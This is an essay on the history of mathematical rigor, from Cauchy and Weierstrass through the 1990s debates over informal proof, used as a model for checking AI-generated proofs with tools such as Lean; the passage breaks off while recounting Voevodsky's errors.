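# Mathematical rigorization as a model for verifying AI-generated work, and where the model fails

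## What the comparison claims, and the terms it needs

Rigorization is the raising of the accepted standard of mathematical proof. It happened mainly in analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus, between about 1821 and 1900, when mathematicians precisely defined ideas that their predecessors had used intuitively. Mathematicians and writers on artificial intelligence now cite that history, and some related ones, because AI systems produce proofs, computer programs and written reports faster than people can check them, and mathematics seems to have once had unreliable habits and corrected them.

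Mathematics already has a shortage of people to check proofs. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) described an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős that held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and in several cases the submitters had said they were unqualified to judge. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than anyone can verify them if AI tools soon handle a reasonable share of research-level tasks. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, published in November, Lehalle (2026) wrote that automated submissions had already led several journals to suspend the evaluation of new manuscripts, though he cites only *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim makes a similar complaint in remarks that appear in *Theoretical Physics Slop*.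 He took a while to see that one published paper was nonsense, and he expects more papers to pass review "because they look technically correct".

The largest case so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved it. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that no human could digest that much. But by the next day, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through a checking program and expressed full confidence in the result.

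### The argument from history

In the comparison, a field starts with loose practice. In calculus, Newton and Leibniz reasoned about infinitely small quantities that neither man had defined exactly. AI produces fluent text or code, but the fluency is no evidence that the steps are correct. Errors accumulate because readers judge by intuition, which is unreliable on unfamiliar material. People in the field then adopt a higher standard, which in analysis meant exact definitions and for AI output might mean some kind of compulsory checking. Work done to the new standard is more reliable, and others can build on it without redoing it.

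Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (March 2026) has the fullest version of the historical half of the comparison. It describes the effort to rewrite all of mathematics in Lean and judges it against two earlier campaigns for rigor. The favourable precedent is the work of Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass, who gave analysis its definitions of a limit and a continuous function. In its account, the looseness of calculus did little harm for about 150 years, since scientists learned where the methods worked. The pressure for rigor came in the early nineteenth century from new objects, such as infinite sums and jagged curves, that behaved in ways nobody's intuition had anticipated, and not simply from accumulated errors. Weierstrass and his colleagues made definitions as precise as they needed to answer particular questions about functions. David Hilbert made the same point in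 1905, when he said that scientists should first find rooms worth wandering in, and strengthen the foundations when signs appear that they will not hold.

Bourbaki, a secret society of French mathematicians formed in the 1930s to write a modern textbook, is the cautionary precedent. It produced more than 40 volumes in a style that preferred the most general statement and left out examples and intuition. Algebraic geometry became more reliable under its influence, and an error-prone Italian school of the subject faded. But leading institutions in the United States and parts of Europe also sidelined combinatorics and graph theory for decades, because those concrete, visual fields fit the style poorly. Quanta Magazine raises the same concern about Lean. A group of users decides which definitions enter the shared library, every later proof has to fit those definitions, and the system suits number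 theory better than graph theory. Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University worries that mathematicians will drift towards whatever is easy to write in Lean without noticing.

Two things limit how far this argument applies. The article compares one campaign for rigor among mathematicians with another and gives AI only a few lines. Other writers take the step from how mathematicians disciplined themselves to how to check what a machine produces. The article's complaint about the effort formalization requires has also dated quickly. In March a proof usually took months to write and vet in Lean. Later in the year Claude produced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The worry about uniformity does not depend on how much effort formalization takes, and easier formalization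 could make the problem worse.

Tao uses a different episode, the crisis in foundations of roughly 1900 to 1930, and draws a lesson more about goals than correctness. Russell's paradox and then Gödel's theorems forced mathematicians to write down assumptions they had never stated, which gave them an explicit framework for truth. Tao thinks AI now puts the same strain on the profession's unwritten values, such as what counts as a contribution and who deserves credit, and that mathematicians will have to make those explicit too.

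*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes the nineteenth-century sidelining of intuition as a deliberate choice that brought large gains, but it also makes a case for intuition and pictures. An older article, Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, goes back to 1637 and Descartes, whose algebra let people solve geometric problems without seeing what they were doing. Newton thought that nobody could understand mathematics that way, but mathematicians now use such methods without hesitation. This is a precedent for handing work over to a method rather than for raising a standard.

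*Math after AI* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, makes the most sceptical use of history. It argues that for much of the past mathematicians prized calculation and problem-solving above rigor. Sixteenth-century Italians, for example, won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret. On this view, a community of peers who value one another's work has lasted since Archimedes, and the essayist expects that community to keep AI results legible (easy enough for a competent reader to follow and check) by inventing better abstractions. If that is right, rigorization was one phase in the community's history and probably not what made mathematics trustworthy.

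### Informal proof, formal proof and the rest

Much of the disagreement depends on what "proof" means. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose for trained readers, who fill in the routine steps themselves. An example is "2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), so the sum of two even numbers is even." A formal proof is written in a precise logical language in which every step follows a stated rule, so a program can check it. The formal version of this argument has to declare that *a* and *b* are whole numbers, spell out the definition of "even", and cite the distributive law to justify the equation.

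Nearly all published mathematics is informal. As Aaronson writes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, when mathematicians call a theorem "proved", they mean they agree that all the ideas for a formal proof are in place and that only rote coding remains, which none of them intends to do. Logicians showed early in the twentieth century that such coding was possible in principle. According to Avigad's *Mathematics and the Formal Turn* (2023), it became possible in practice around 1970, when the first proof assistants appeared.

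A proof assistant is a program that lets people or AI systems write formal proofs and then checks them. Lean, for example, rejects a proof if any step fails to follow. Trusting the verdict means trusting the kernel, the small part of the program that does the checking. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the books balance without knowing anything about the business. Most Lean proofs build on mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human reviewers vet.

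Formalization is the translation of a statement or proof from prose into such a language, and autoformalization is formalization done by an AI system. The Fermat project is an example of both. Andrew Wiles's 1995 paper ran to 129 pages, and the Lean version runs to 13 million lines. Most of that growth comes from the large literature that Wiles relied on and his readers already accepted. Claude had to formalize whatever mathlib lacked, some 29,500 theorems in the final version. The theorem's statement can also be mistranslated. Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and Avigad notes that checking this takes a careful audit when the statement rests on complex machinery.

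An informal norm is a rule of conduct or style that a community upholds through teaching, refereeing and reputation. For example, *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the habit of accepting a proof despite minor, fixable errors, which would make a kernel reject it.

### Why checking can cost less than producing

Finding two factors of 8,051 requires a search, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Proofs often have the same asymmetry. If a proof has *n* steps and its producer, human or AI, has *b* plausible moves at each step, there are up to *bⁿ* routes to explore. With 20 steps and 10 moves, that is 10²⁰ routes, while someone checking the finished proof goes through 20 steps. Nobody searches that blindly, so the figure exaggerates the gap, which exists because the producer has to try routes that fail while the checker follows only the one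 that worked.

The saving depends on the proof containing all its steps. A reader of an informal proof must supply the missing ones, and so repeats part of the producer's search. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that research papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees often do not check them line by line. Referees rely instead on what Klowden and Tao call smell, an experienced reader's early sense of whether an argument is sound. Smell worked tolerably well on human authors because poor judgement tended to show on the surface of their writing. AI developers train their models to produce text that looks like a correct proof, which removes that signal.

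Formal proof restores the asymmetry, but it takes more work to write. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing an argument takes five to ten times as much effort as writing it, which explains why so few people did it. AI systems have since taken over much of that work, and the checking that remains takes little computing time. Xataka reported that one independent checker accepted Alpöge's 17 million lines in 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, equivalent to about 37 hours on a single thread.

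Mathematics suits this arrangement best because mathematicians agree on the rules. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict one another. The claim was far outside the mainstream, yet when critics pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, Nelson acknowledged the flaw and withdrew the claim. Klowden and Tao tell the story to show how rarely disputes end this way in other fields, which is partly why they call mathematics a "sandbox" for studying AI elsewhere. Computational Complexity adds that AI tackles proofs mainly because they can be graded right or wrong.

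Even here, easy checking establishes only correctness. Tao divides solving a problem into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. A kernel does only the second. Lehalle says that referees spend most of their effort judging whether a problem is worth solving and whether the chain of reasoning is useful to others, neither of which Lean code can establish.

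### Four points of comparison

Whether the history of rigor is a guide to AI output depends first on pace. Scientists lived with loose calculus for a century and a half, and repairing it took most of another century. AI's advances in mathematics have come within months of each other. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, exactly six months separated OpenAI's result on a well-known Erdős conjecture from Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, was solved in between. A community that changes its standards by training its successors cannot move that fast. But checking has become faster too. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and mathlib organisations certified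 the proof one day after he released it.

The producer's standing also matters. Nelson was a peer with a reputation to lose, whom colleagues could question and who could understand an objection and concede. It is unclear who fills that role for an AI-written proof. Alpöge said that he was presenting his argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. Tao would still hold the human authors answerable, and says they should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The opposing view is that nobody needs to vouch for a formal proof, since its correctness no longer depends on anyone's honesty or diligence.

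The comparison also has to specify what kind of remedy it means. Weierstrass's definitions spread as informal norms, through lectures, textbooks and referees, and no machine enforced them. Truly formal proofs remained an object of theory throughout, as Quanta Magazine points out. The remedies available in 2026 include proof assistants such as Lean and rules of conduct such as those in the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics from June 2026, which include that authors disclose the tools they used. The rules of conduct are more like the old remedy if it worked because people absorbed it and changed how they thought, but if it worked because it made hidden steps explicit, Lean takes that further than any textbook did.

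The last question is whether the work can be stated as a theorem. Computer scientists already use proof assistants to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, but somebody has to write the specification first. It may be impossible to write one for a physics paper or a report on the state of a market. Lehalle describes this difficulty for engineers, who cannot put reality directly into a formal system. They have to model the domain and describe their sensors and actuators in the system's language, and they have to keep correcting the model because no model captures reality exactly. The kernel can confirm what follows from the model, but the engineer still has to find out by other means whether the model fits the machine.

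## 1821 to 1900: how the standard of proof rose in analysis

Around 1735 Leonhard Euler found that the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6, or about 1.645. He treated the infinite series for the sine function as an ordinary polynomial and applied a rule about the roots of polynomials. He had no justification for treating an infinite expression as a finite one, but the answer was right, and a doubter could test it with arithmetic, since the first hundred terms already add up to about 1.635. *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* (Grabiner, 1983) describes this as typical of eighteenth-century analysis, when mathematicians could often verify their discoveries by the results and left the justification of their methods to introductions and popular books.

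Augustin-Louis Cauchy wanted more than that in his 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse*, which grew from his lectures at the École Polytechnique, the Paris school where the French state trained scientists and engineers. He wrote that most algebraic formulas hold only under certain conditions and for certain values, so he would not assume that what works for finite expressions also works for infinite ones. He proved Euler's result again by calculating the gap between π²/6 and the sum of the first *n* terms and showing that it eventually falls below any given positive number.

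Before Cauchy, Jean d'Alembert and others had learned to estimate the error from stopping an infinite series after *n* terms. Cauchy reversed the procedure, starting from the largest acceptable error and looking for an *n* that kept the error below it. Grabiner traces the letter ε, which mathematicians still use for that tolerance, to the French word *erreur*.

### Thirty-two years to correct a theorem

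The same book contained a theorem that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is itself continuous. The theorem is false as modern readers interpret it, because a series can converge more and more slowly near some point and its sum can jump there.

In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel wrote that Cauchy's theorem "suffers exceptions". He had already complained about how carelessly his colleagues handled infinite series, in a letter that January cited by Viertel (2020) in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence*. In 1847 Philipp Seidel and George Stokes published further exceptions and worked on the condition that Cauchy had left out, now known as uniform convergence. Cauchy said nothing about the subject for decades, according to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021). In 1853 he published an amended theorem and explained why an example much like Abel's did not contradict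 it, without mentioning Abel.

A counterexample first raised doubt after five years, but the diagnosis took 26 and Cauchy's own correction 32. Grabiner notes that in the 1820s nobody could tell how much depended on the missing distinction, because proofs about convergence were so new. A proof assistant would have rejected Cauchy's argument at the faulty step, but somebody would still have had to work out which condition to add. The episode also weakens the idea that critics can count on an answer when a proof's producer is their peer. Edward Nelson withdrew his claim about arithmetic when critics found the flaw, but Cauchy left Abel's objection unanswered for 27 years.

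Historians still disagree about what Cauchy meant. The usual view is that he added uniform convergence in 1853. Katz and Katz (2011), in *Cauchy's continuum*, argue that this reads a later concept into his work. Cauchy reasoned with infinitely small quantities, and they think he required the error to vanish at infinitely small values of *x* as well as at ordinary numbers. According to *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011), Abel had understood the condition as covering only ordinary numbers, which is why his counterexample worked. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) argues that Cauchy's proofs never use the pattern "for every … there is …", on which the modern condition depends. On this reading, the theorem of 1821 may have been badly expressed and not simply wrong. The comparison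 with AI holds whichever view is right. Cauchy expressed his condition with the word "always", and two centuries later specialists cannot agree on what it covered, which is a failure of statement fidelity between mathematicians.

### What a reader can check

Cauchy gave his definitions in words and turned them into inequalities when a proof called for them. Weierstrass's definition of a limit, which students still learn, has the inequality built in:

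*f*(*x*) tends to *L* as *x* tends to *a* if, for every number ε > 0, there is a number δ > 0 such that |*f*(*x*) − *L*| < ε whenever 0 < |*x* − *a*| < δ.

The vertical bars give the size of a difference without its sign. A sceptic chooses ε, as small as they like, and the prover must reply with a δ that works.

Intuitively, *x*² tends to 4 as *x* tends to 2 because it gets closer and closer to 4. But as *x* climbs from 1 towards 2, *x*² also gets closer and closer to 5. Only 4 satisfies the definition. If the sceptic chooses ε = 1/2, no δ works for 5, because when *x* is just below 2, *x*² is less than 4 and so more than 1 away from 5.

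For 4 there is always a δ, namely the smaller of 1 and ε/5. The proof is short:

- Suppose 0 < |*x* − 2| < δ. Since δ is at most 1, *x* lies between 1 and 3, and so |*x* + 2| < 5.
- Factor the difference: |*x*² − 4| = |*x* − 2| × |*x* + 2|.
- The first factor is less than ε/5 and the second is less than 5, so the product is less than ε.

A reader who can factor and multiply inequalities can check every line without a picture of the curve and without trusting the author. The reader also does not need to know how the author found ε/5, which usually takes some working backwards. Suppose the author had carelessly offered δ = ε/5 alone. With ε = 10 this gives δ = 2, which allows *x* = 3.9. But 3.9² is 15.21, which differs from 4 by 11.21, more than ε. This one value refutes the proof, and a student could find it as easily as a professor.

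Cauchy's proofs by inequalities still relied on unproved assumptions about the real numbers. He took it as obvious, for instance, that an increasing sequence with an upper bound must approach a limit. A reader could approve each step of a proof and still miss an assumption like this. Richard Dedekind later constructed the real numbers from the rational numbers, which made it possible to prove that such sequences have limits.

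### How the standard spread

Karl Weierstrass did more than anyone to make this way of working normal, mostly through his lectures. He taught at a trade institute in Berlin from 1856 and became a full professor at the university in 1864. He published little of his basic approach, so mathematicians elsewhere learned it from students' notes, which circulated by hand.

Viertel traced uniform convergence through notes from Weierstrass's lectures and found the earliest firm evidence in those Hermann Schwarz took at the trade institute in 1861. Weierstrass warned the class that rules for finite sums often fail for infinite ones. He then required that one value of *n* work for all values of *x*, the condition that Cauchy's theorem needed. As far as Viertel knows, Weierstrass never referred to that theorem, to Seidel or to Stokes. The correction therefore entered common use through Weierstrass's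 pupils, and he had reached it separately from the public exchange between Abel and Cauchy.

Uniform convergence spread slowly and unevenly. Ludwig Thomé, who had studied in Berlin from 1863, used the idea in a research paper in 1866. Reinhold Hoppe had used the same German phrase in an 1865 textbook, described in its title as giving a rigorous foundation for calculus, but he meant the relative speed at which two series converge. In 1880, 59 years after Cauchy's book, Salvatore Pincherle published an Italian introduction to Weierstrass's theory, working from a copy of notes that Adolf Hurwitz had taken two years earlier.

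The lecture notes were unreliable. From 1862 Weierstrass lectured sitting down, because of his health, while a student wrote his dictation on the blackboard, and errors could enter at either stage. Hurwitz and Ferdinand Rudio both attended the course of 1878, yet their notes differ so much that Viertel says one might doubt they describe the same lectures. Hurwitz also seems to have misunderstood a point about power series and claimed too much for them. Weierstrass's own wording did not become steadily more exact, and a student's notes from 1880–81 return to a purely verbal definition after more symbolic ones. Nobody enforced a single version. The informal standard could survive faulty notes because people who had absorbed the idea could correct them, but they needed years of training first. Lean users who import a definition from mathlib all get the same one immediately, though they do not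 learn from the import why it takes that form.

Printed dates can also be unreliable. Weierstrass's collected works contain a paper dated 1841 that uses uniform convergence in modern terms. Viertel argues that someone revised the paper before it appeared in 1894, partly because it uses vertical bars for absolute value, which do not appear in notes by Weierstrass's students until about 1870.

### Heaviside and the compromise

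The higher standard also kept useful work out of print. Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English physicist, solved the equations of electrical circuits by replacing the instruction "differentiate" with a letter, *p*, and treating *p* as a number. For example, if *y* starts at zero and *dy/dt* + *y* = 1, his method rewrites the equation as (*p* + 1)*y* = 1, so *y* = 1/(*p* + 1). Expanding this as an ordinary fraction gives 1/*p* − 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ − …, and reading 1/*p* as "integrate" turns that into *t* − *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 − …, the series for 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ. Substituting the answer into the original equation confirms that it is correct, although no step had a justification.

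In 1894 Heaviside submitted the third part of a series on these methods to the Royal Society. In *Referee's report by William Burnside*, the mathematician advised against publishing it. He criticised the mathematical method over nine pages, and also wanted Heaviside to drop a remark about "Quaternian professors" that might give offence. That September, in *Letter from Oliver Heaviside*, Heaviside replied that he could not for a moment entertain the idea that the paper was not worth printing, and that he would rather publish it elsewhere.

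*Heaviside's Operational Calculus and the Attempts to Rigorise It* (Lützen, 1979) attributes the hostility Heaviside faced to his use of divergent series, whose terms do not add up to a finite total. The symbolic trick had been familiar in Britain and France before he was born. Heaviside went on as before, asking whether he should refuse his dinner "because I do not fully understand the process of digestion". According to Quanta Magazine, he was still complaining in 1899 about the "wet blankets of the rigorists". He had a point, but he ignored the conditions under which his rules held, and some of his answers were wrong.

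Mathematicians kept Weierstrass's definitions and eventually built theories that let physicists calculate more or less as Heaviside had. An engineer wrote in *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930) that thirteen years of work, beginning with papers by Bromwich and K. W. Wagner, had put the calculus on a secure logical footing. For more than twenty years before that work began, people had used a method that nobody could fully justify. They had some safety because they could substitute a solution back into its equation or measure a circuit. People can use AI output with similar safety when they can test it as easily, but a long abstract proof usually gives a reader nothing to measure.

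### Errors or teaching

Historians disagree about why the standard rose. Grabiner finds that eighteenth-century mathematicians were usually right even without firm definitions, so she points to pressures other than error. They dealt mostly with well-behaved functions from physical problems, and mathematicians like Euler had a good sense of which methods to trust. In 1734 Bishop Berkeley mocked the infinitely small increments of calculus as "ghosts of departed quantities", and some of his criticisms were correct. By 1772 Joseph-Louis Lagrange was calling higher mathematics "decadent", because the old methods seemed close to exhausted. In 1784 he and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy made the foundations of calculus a prize question, and no entry satisfied him.

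Mathematicians had often lived on the patronage of royal courts. In her account, the catalyst was that, as the courts declined, more of them earned a living by teaching students of science and engineering, and had to explain what a limit is. Lagrange's and Cauchy's books on foundations came from such courses, and Dedekind first thought about the continuity of the real numbers while teaching in Zurich.

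Quinn's *A Revolution in Mathematics?* (2012) gives errors more weight than Grabiner does. Mathematicians, he writes, easily made mistakes with infinite series and infinitely small quantities and had no reliable internal test for them. They settled doubtful cases by comparing them with accepted results, deferring to authorities or looking at the physical world. His account conflicts with Grabiner's less than it seems to, since Euler was usually right partly because he could test his sums. Her argument is also strongest for the years before 1821, and Abel's exceptions came later, from less familiar kinds of series. Both causes were present in Weierstrass's 1861 course, where he introduced the new condition to beginners by warning them about a common mistake.

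If errors drove the rise in standards, a machine check can replace much of what the nineteenth century achieved, because the aim was to keep out false results, and a check can do that without teaching anyone anything. The standard for AI output should then rise first where mistakes are serious and easy to see. If teaching drove the rise, a machine check leaves out the need to explain that raised the standard. Cauchy and Weierstrass had to be explicit because their students did not share their intuition. The nearest equivalent for an AI-written proof is a person who has to teach it, which is close to Tao's demand that authors be able to give an expert-level talk on their result. The evidence favours teaching, at least for how the change began, so a machine check is probably not enough on its own.

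### Quinn's revolution, 1890 to 1930

Quinn thinks the decisive break came after Cauchy and Weierstrass, between about 1890 and 1930, and that most mathematicians do not know it happened. He argues that mathematics had been partly an experimental science, because outside checks helped to decide what was true, and that after the break an argument was valid if it broke no rules. Definitions became self-contained, so any property of an object had to be deduced from its definition. Proofs could no longer rely on physical intuition, on the fact that Euler had done the same, or on an author's inability to imagine another possibility. These rules let mathematicians accept results they would have rejected on intuition, such as Giuseppe Peano's curve of 1890, which fills an entire square.

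Outside checks no longer protected the new method, so its inputs had to be completely reliable. Mathematicians reclassified some old theorems as unproved and stopped accepting some methods for publication. Quinn attributes this strictness to proof by contradiction, in which even a small false statement can eventually invalidate whatever depends on it. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had so much numerical evidence that a scientist could treat it as fact, though a mathematician could not safely build on it. The same reasoning applies to a library that accepts AI-written results without checking them, since later authors will use them as premises.

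Some eminent mathematicians objected. Henri Poincaré thought that Dedekind's construction of the real numbers damaged the intuitive understanding of continuity, and Felix Klein was still denouncing the new methods in the 1920s. Younger mathematicians adopted them anyway, and within a few generations most of the profession had done so. The whole process took 109 years, counting from Cauchy's book to the end of Quinn's period.

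Quinn also claims that success under the old methods was mostly limited to an elite with exceptional intuition, whereas ordinary mathematicians could use the new ones with confidence. Macbeth and Eckl (2020) discussed the article on a Lean users' forum, where Heather Macbeth picked out this advantage of rigor as interesting. Exact rules let strangers contribute because others can check their work without knowing them, and this matters more when the stranger is an AI system.

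On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2011), in *Frank Quinn article in January Notices*, judged the main thesis of Quinn's article correct and important. A reply in the same thread criticized Quinn's remark that "true" in mathematics now means "impossible to contradict". For some statements, the axioms refute neither the statement nor its negation, so both would be true under that definition. The objection is sound, but Quinn's history does not depend on the remark.

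In 2012 Quinn worried that schools still taught mathematics in a nineteenth-century way and that research money was moving towards applied work. He feared that mathematicians who did not understand why their methods worked would be unable to defend them. He did not discuss AI, but the same ignorance would also be a handicap now, when mathematicians have to decide which parts of their practice to hand over to machines.

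David Hilbert suggested that mathematical deduction might be a model for the other sciences. Quinn calls the proposal a failure, because nobody can describe a physical thing precisely enough for strict logic to be safe. He gives the example of cold fusion. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons measured excess energy in some of their experiments, ruled out the electrochemical explanations they could think of and concluded that hydrogen was fusing in the electrodes. Ruling out alternatives is a standard form of argument in mathematics, but in a laboratory no one can be sure of having listed them all. Quinn thinks that a search for the radiation fusion gives off would have led them to re-examine the electrochemistry.

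## 1900 to 2013: how human peers caught errors and missed them

By about 1930 mathematicians agreed on what a proof could use, but only other mathematicians could decide whether a paper followed those rules. A journal editor asked one or more specialists, called referees, to read it before publication. If the result mattered, groups elsewhere worked through it in seminars, and anyone who built on it had a chance of noticing that it led to a contradiction. Readers relied on the author's reputation for anything these checks did not cover.

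In the late 1880s Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite judged Henri Poincaré's prize essay on celestial mechanics and missed a major mistake, which Poincaré later found himself. In his 1898 doctoral dissertation, Poul Heegaard pointed out subtle errors in Poincaré's work on topology, which Poincaré admitted and repaired the next year. In 1900 Poincaré announced a way to recognise the three-dimensional sphere, but in 1904 he withdrew it and gave a counterexample. Jeremy Gray and Morris Hirsch recount these episodes in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), a collection of replies to an article on speculative work. Gray thinks perhaps ten people could follow Poincaré at his most inspired, which left much of the checking to Poincaré himself.

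Much of what mathematicians knew about which results were reliable never reached print, so a reader without colleagues in the field would not have known it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston (1994) recalled being suspicious, as a graduate student at Berkeley, of results that papers cited without proof. When he asked, somebody could explain the argument or send him to a person who could. People in the field also knew which published theorems were false and which proofs were incomplete.

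### What a referee's approval means

According to what philosophers call the standard view, what makes an informal proof correct is that someone could turn it into a formal one with enough work. Scott Aaronson's remark that only rote coding remains once a theorem is "proved" is a version of this view. In Jeremy Avigad's 2021 version, a mathematician who judges a proof correct is in effect judging that a formal proof exists, whether or not the mathematician would put it that way. Jody Azzouni uses the idea to explain why mathematicians agree so often about which proofs are correct. Defenders of the view disagree about whether the translation is routine or takes some creativity.

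In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) survey objections to the standard view and add their own. Michael Detlefsen objects that mathematicians seldom formalize their proofs and do not write them so that a formal version is apparent. Fenner Tanswell points out that one informal proof can have many formal versions, so it can hardly be an abbreviation of any particular one. Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement, and argued that it would ruin mathematics because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson add that the standard view has the order backwards, because logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. If accepted proofs can be formalized, the logicians succeeded, but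 that does not explain what made the proofs valuable.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Under the standard view, disputes about correctness can be settled definitively, as the one over Edward Nelson's claim about arithmetic was, and the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence that at least one very long informal proof had a formal counterpart. The critics are stronger on what a proof is for. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics, which fits the unease about Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even if the standard view is right about what correctness is, it leaves open how well a referee can tell whether a formal proof exists.

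### Labels or understanding: the dispute of 1993 and 1994

In the early 1990s physicists such as Edward Witten were making striking claims about geometry and knots without proving them, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate the style. Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, the mathematician whose history of rigor the previous section described, proposed rules for such work in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993).

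Jaffe and Quinn's argument rests on the value of a literature that people can trust. Papers in the main refereed journals were nearly always sound, so mathematicians could build on them without rechecking them. Even a small proportion of serious errors would force everyone to spend much more time checking. They thought readers could cope with a few speculative papers by famous people, but "it is large numbers that are a disaster."

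They also thought unproved claims discouraged the people who might prove them. Someone who proves a conjecture of X becomes known for it, but someone who fills in the details of a theorem by X gets little credit, so a big claim with a sketchy proof can leave a field where nobody wants to supply the missing details. Jaffe had experienced something similar. In 1973 two respected mathematicians announced a result he was working on. Two years later, with no proof in sight, he and two colleagues returned to the problem and eventually found two proofs. The mathematicians who had announced the result retracted their claim a couple of years after that.

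Jaffe and Quinn asked authors either to give a complete proof or to say that the work was incomplete and agree to share the credit. Incomplete work would use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". Ideally, its title would also carry a warning, which would then appear in every citation. Editors and referees would enforce the rule.

Atiyah agreed that authors should separate proved results from plausible ones, but he thought Jaffe and Quinn's general attitude would condemn mathematics "to an arthritic old age", and he pointed to the formulas Euler had found by dubious methods. Gray made the more damaging objection that, as far as he knew, the mathematicians in Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales had all done their best to state correct results. Labeling unproved results cannot warn readers about a mistake that neither the author nor the referee has noticed.

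Labels suit AI-written proofs better, because a person who submits one usually knows whether anyone has checked it. The people who sent proofs to the Erdős database and admitted they could not judge them did roughly what Jaffe and Quinn wanted. Reserving credit for the person who verifies a proof would also give experts a reason to volunteer, which few now have.

Thurston rejected Jaffe and Quinn's framing of the problem. They had cited his theorem about a large class of three-dimensional spaces as a claim that lacked a full published proof and had become a roadblock for many investigators. He replied that mathematicians succeed when people understand mathematics better, not when they fill a quota of theorems, and that understanding passes much more easily between people than through documents. Specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes with gestures and drawings,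 but the same proof takes an hour as a lecture and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which another specialist may need days to read. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts would have needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true.

Thurston's best evidence was his own career. As a young man he quickly proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published them in papers that assumed readers shared his background. Within a couple of years people were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out", though he thought plenty of good problems remained. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he instead sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained his ways of thinking, and held back some proofs so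 that others could find them. The field grew, and other mathematicians found their own proofs of his theorem.

Thurston wanted proofs clear enough that any weakness would be easy to see, and he was not asking for lower standards. He thought people were poor at checking whether a proof was formally correct but good at sensing where it might fail, and that mathematics got most of its reliability from the second skill. He called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, although he expected interactive programs for writing them to become an ordinary tool before long.

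Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), answered that Thurston was too gifted to generalise from his own experience. Experts at the main centres can ask around, but most mathematicians and later generations depend on the written record. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed on the strength of its main ideas long before they could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. Wiles completed the proof, which was published in 1995. The experts were right about the ideas, but nobody could have safely relied on the theorem when they first believed it.

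The foliations episode is probably the closest precedent for a very productive AI system. Thurston's results drove other mathematicians out of the field even though they were correct, so better checking would not have helped. He recognized this and deliberately left room for others the next time. With AI, the people who run the system would have to make that decision.

### Voevodsky's two errors

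Vladimir Voevodsky, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, did much to make other mathematicians worry about undetected errors like his own. He told the story in a lecture, *Univalent Foundations* (2014), which the Institute's newsletter published that summer as *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*.

Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had tried to carry out an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's about shapes. One can describe a space by listing its points, the paths between points, the ways of sliding one path into another, and so on. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic system that records all of these and the rules for combining them. In a paper that Voevodsky dates to 1989 and later authors to 1991, he and Kapranov claimed that strict ∞-groupoids, whose rules of combination hold exactly, could describe every space up to continuous deformation.

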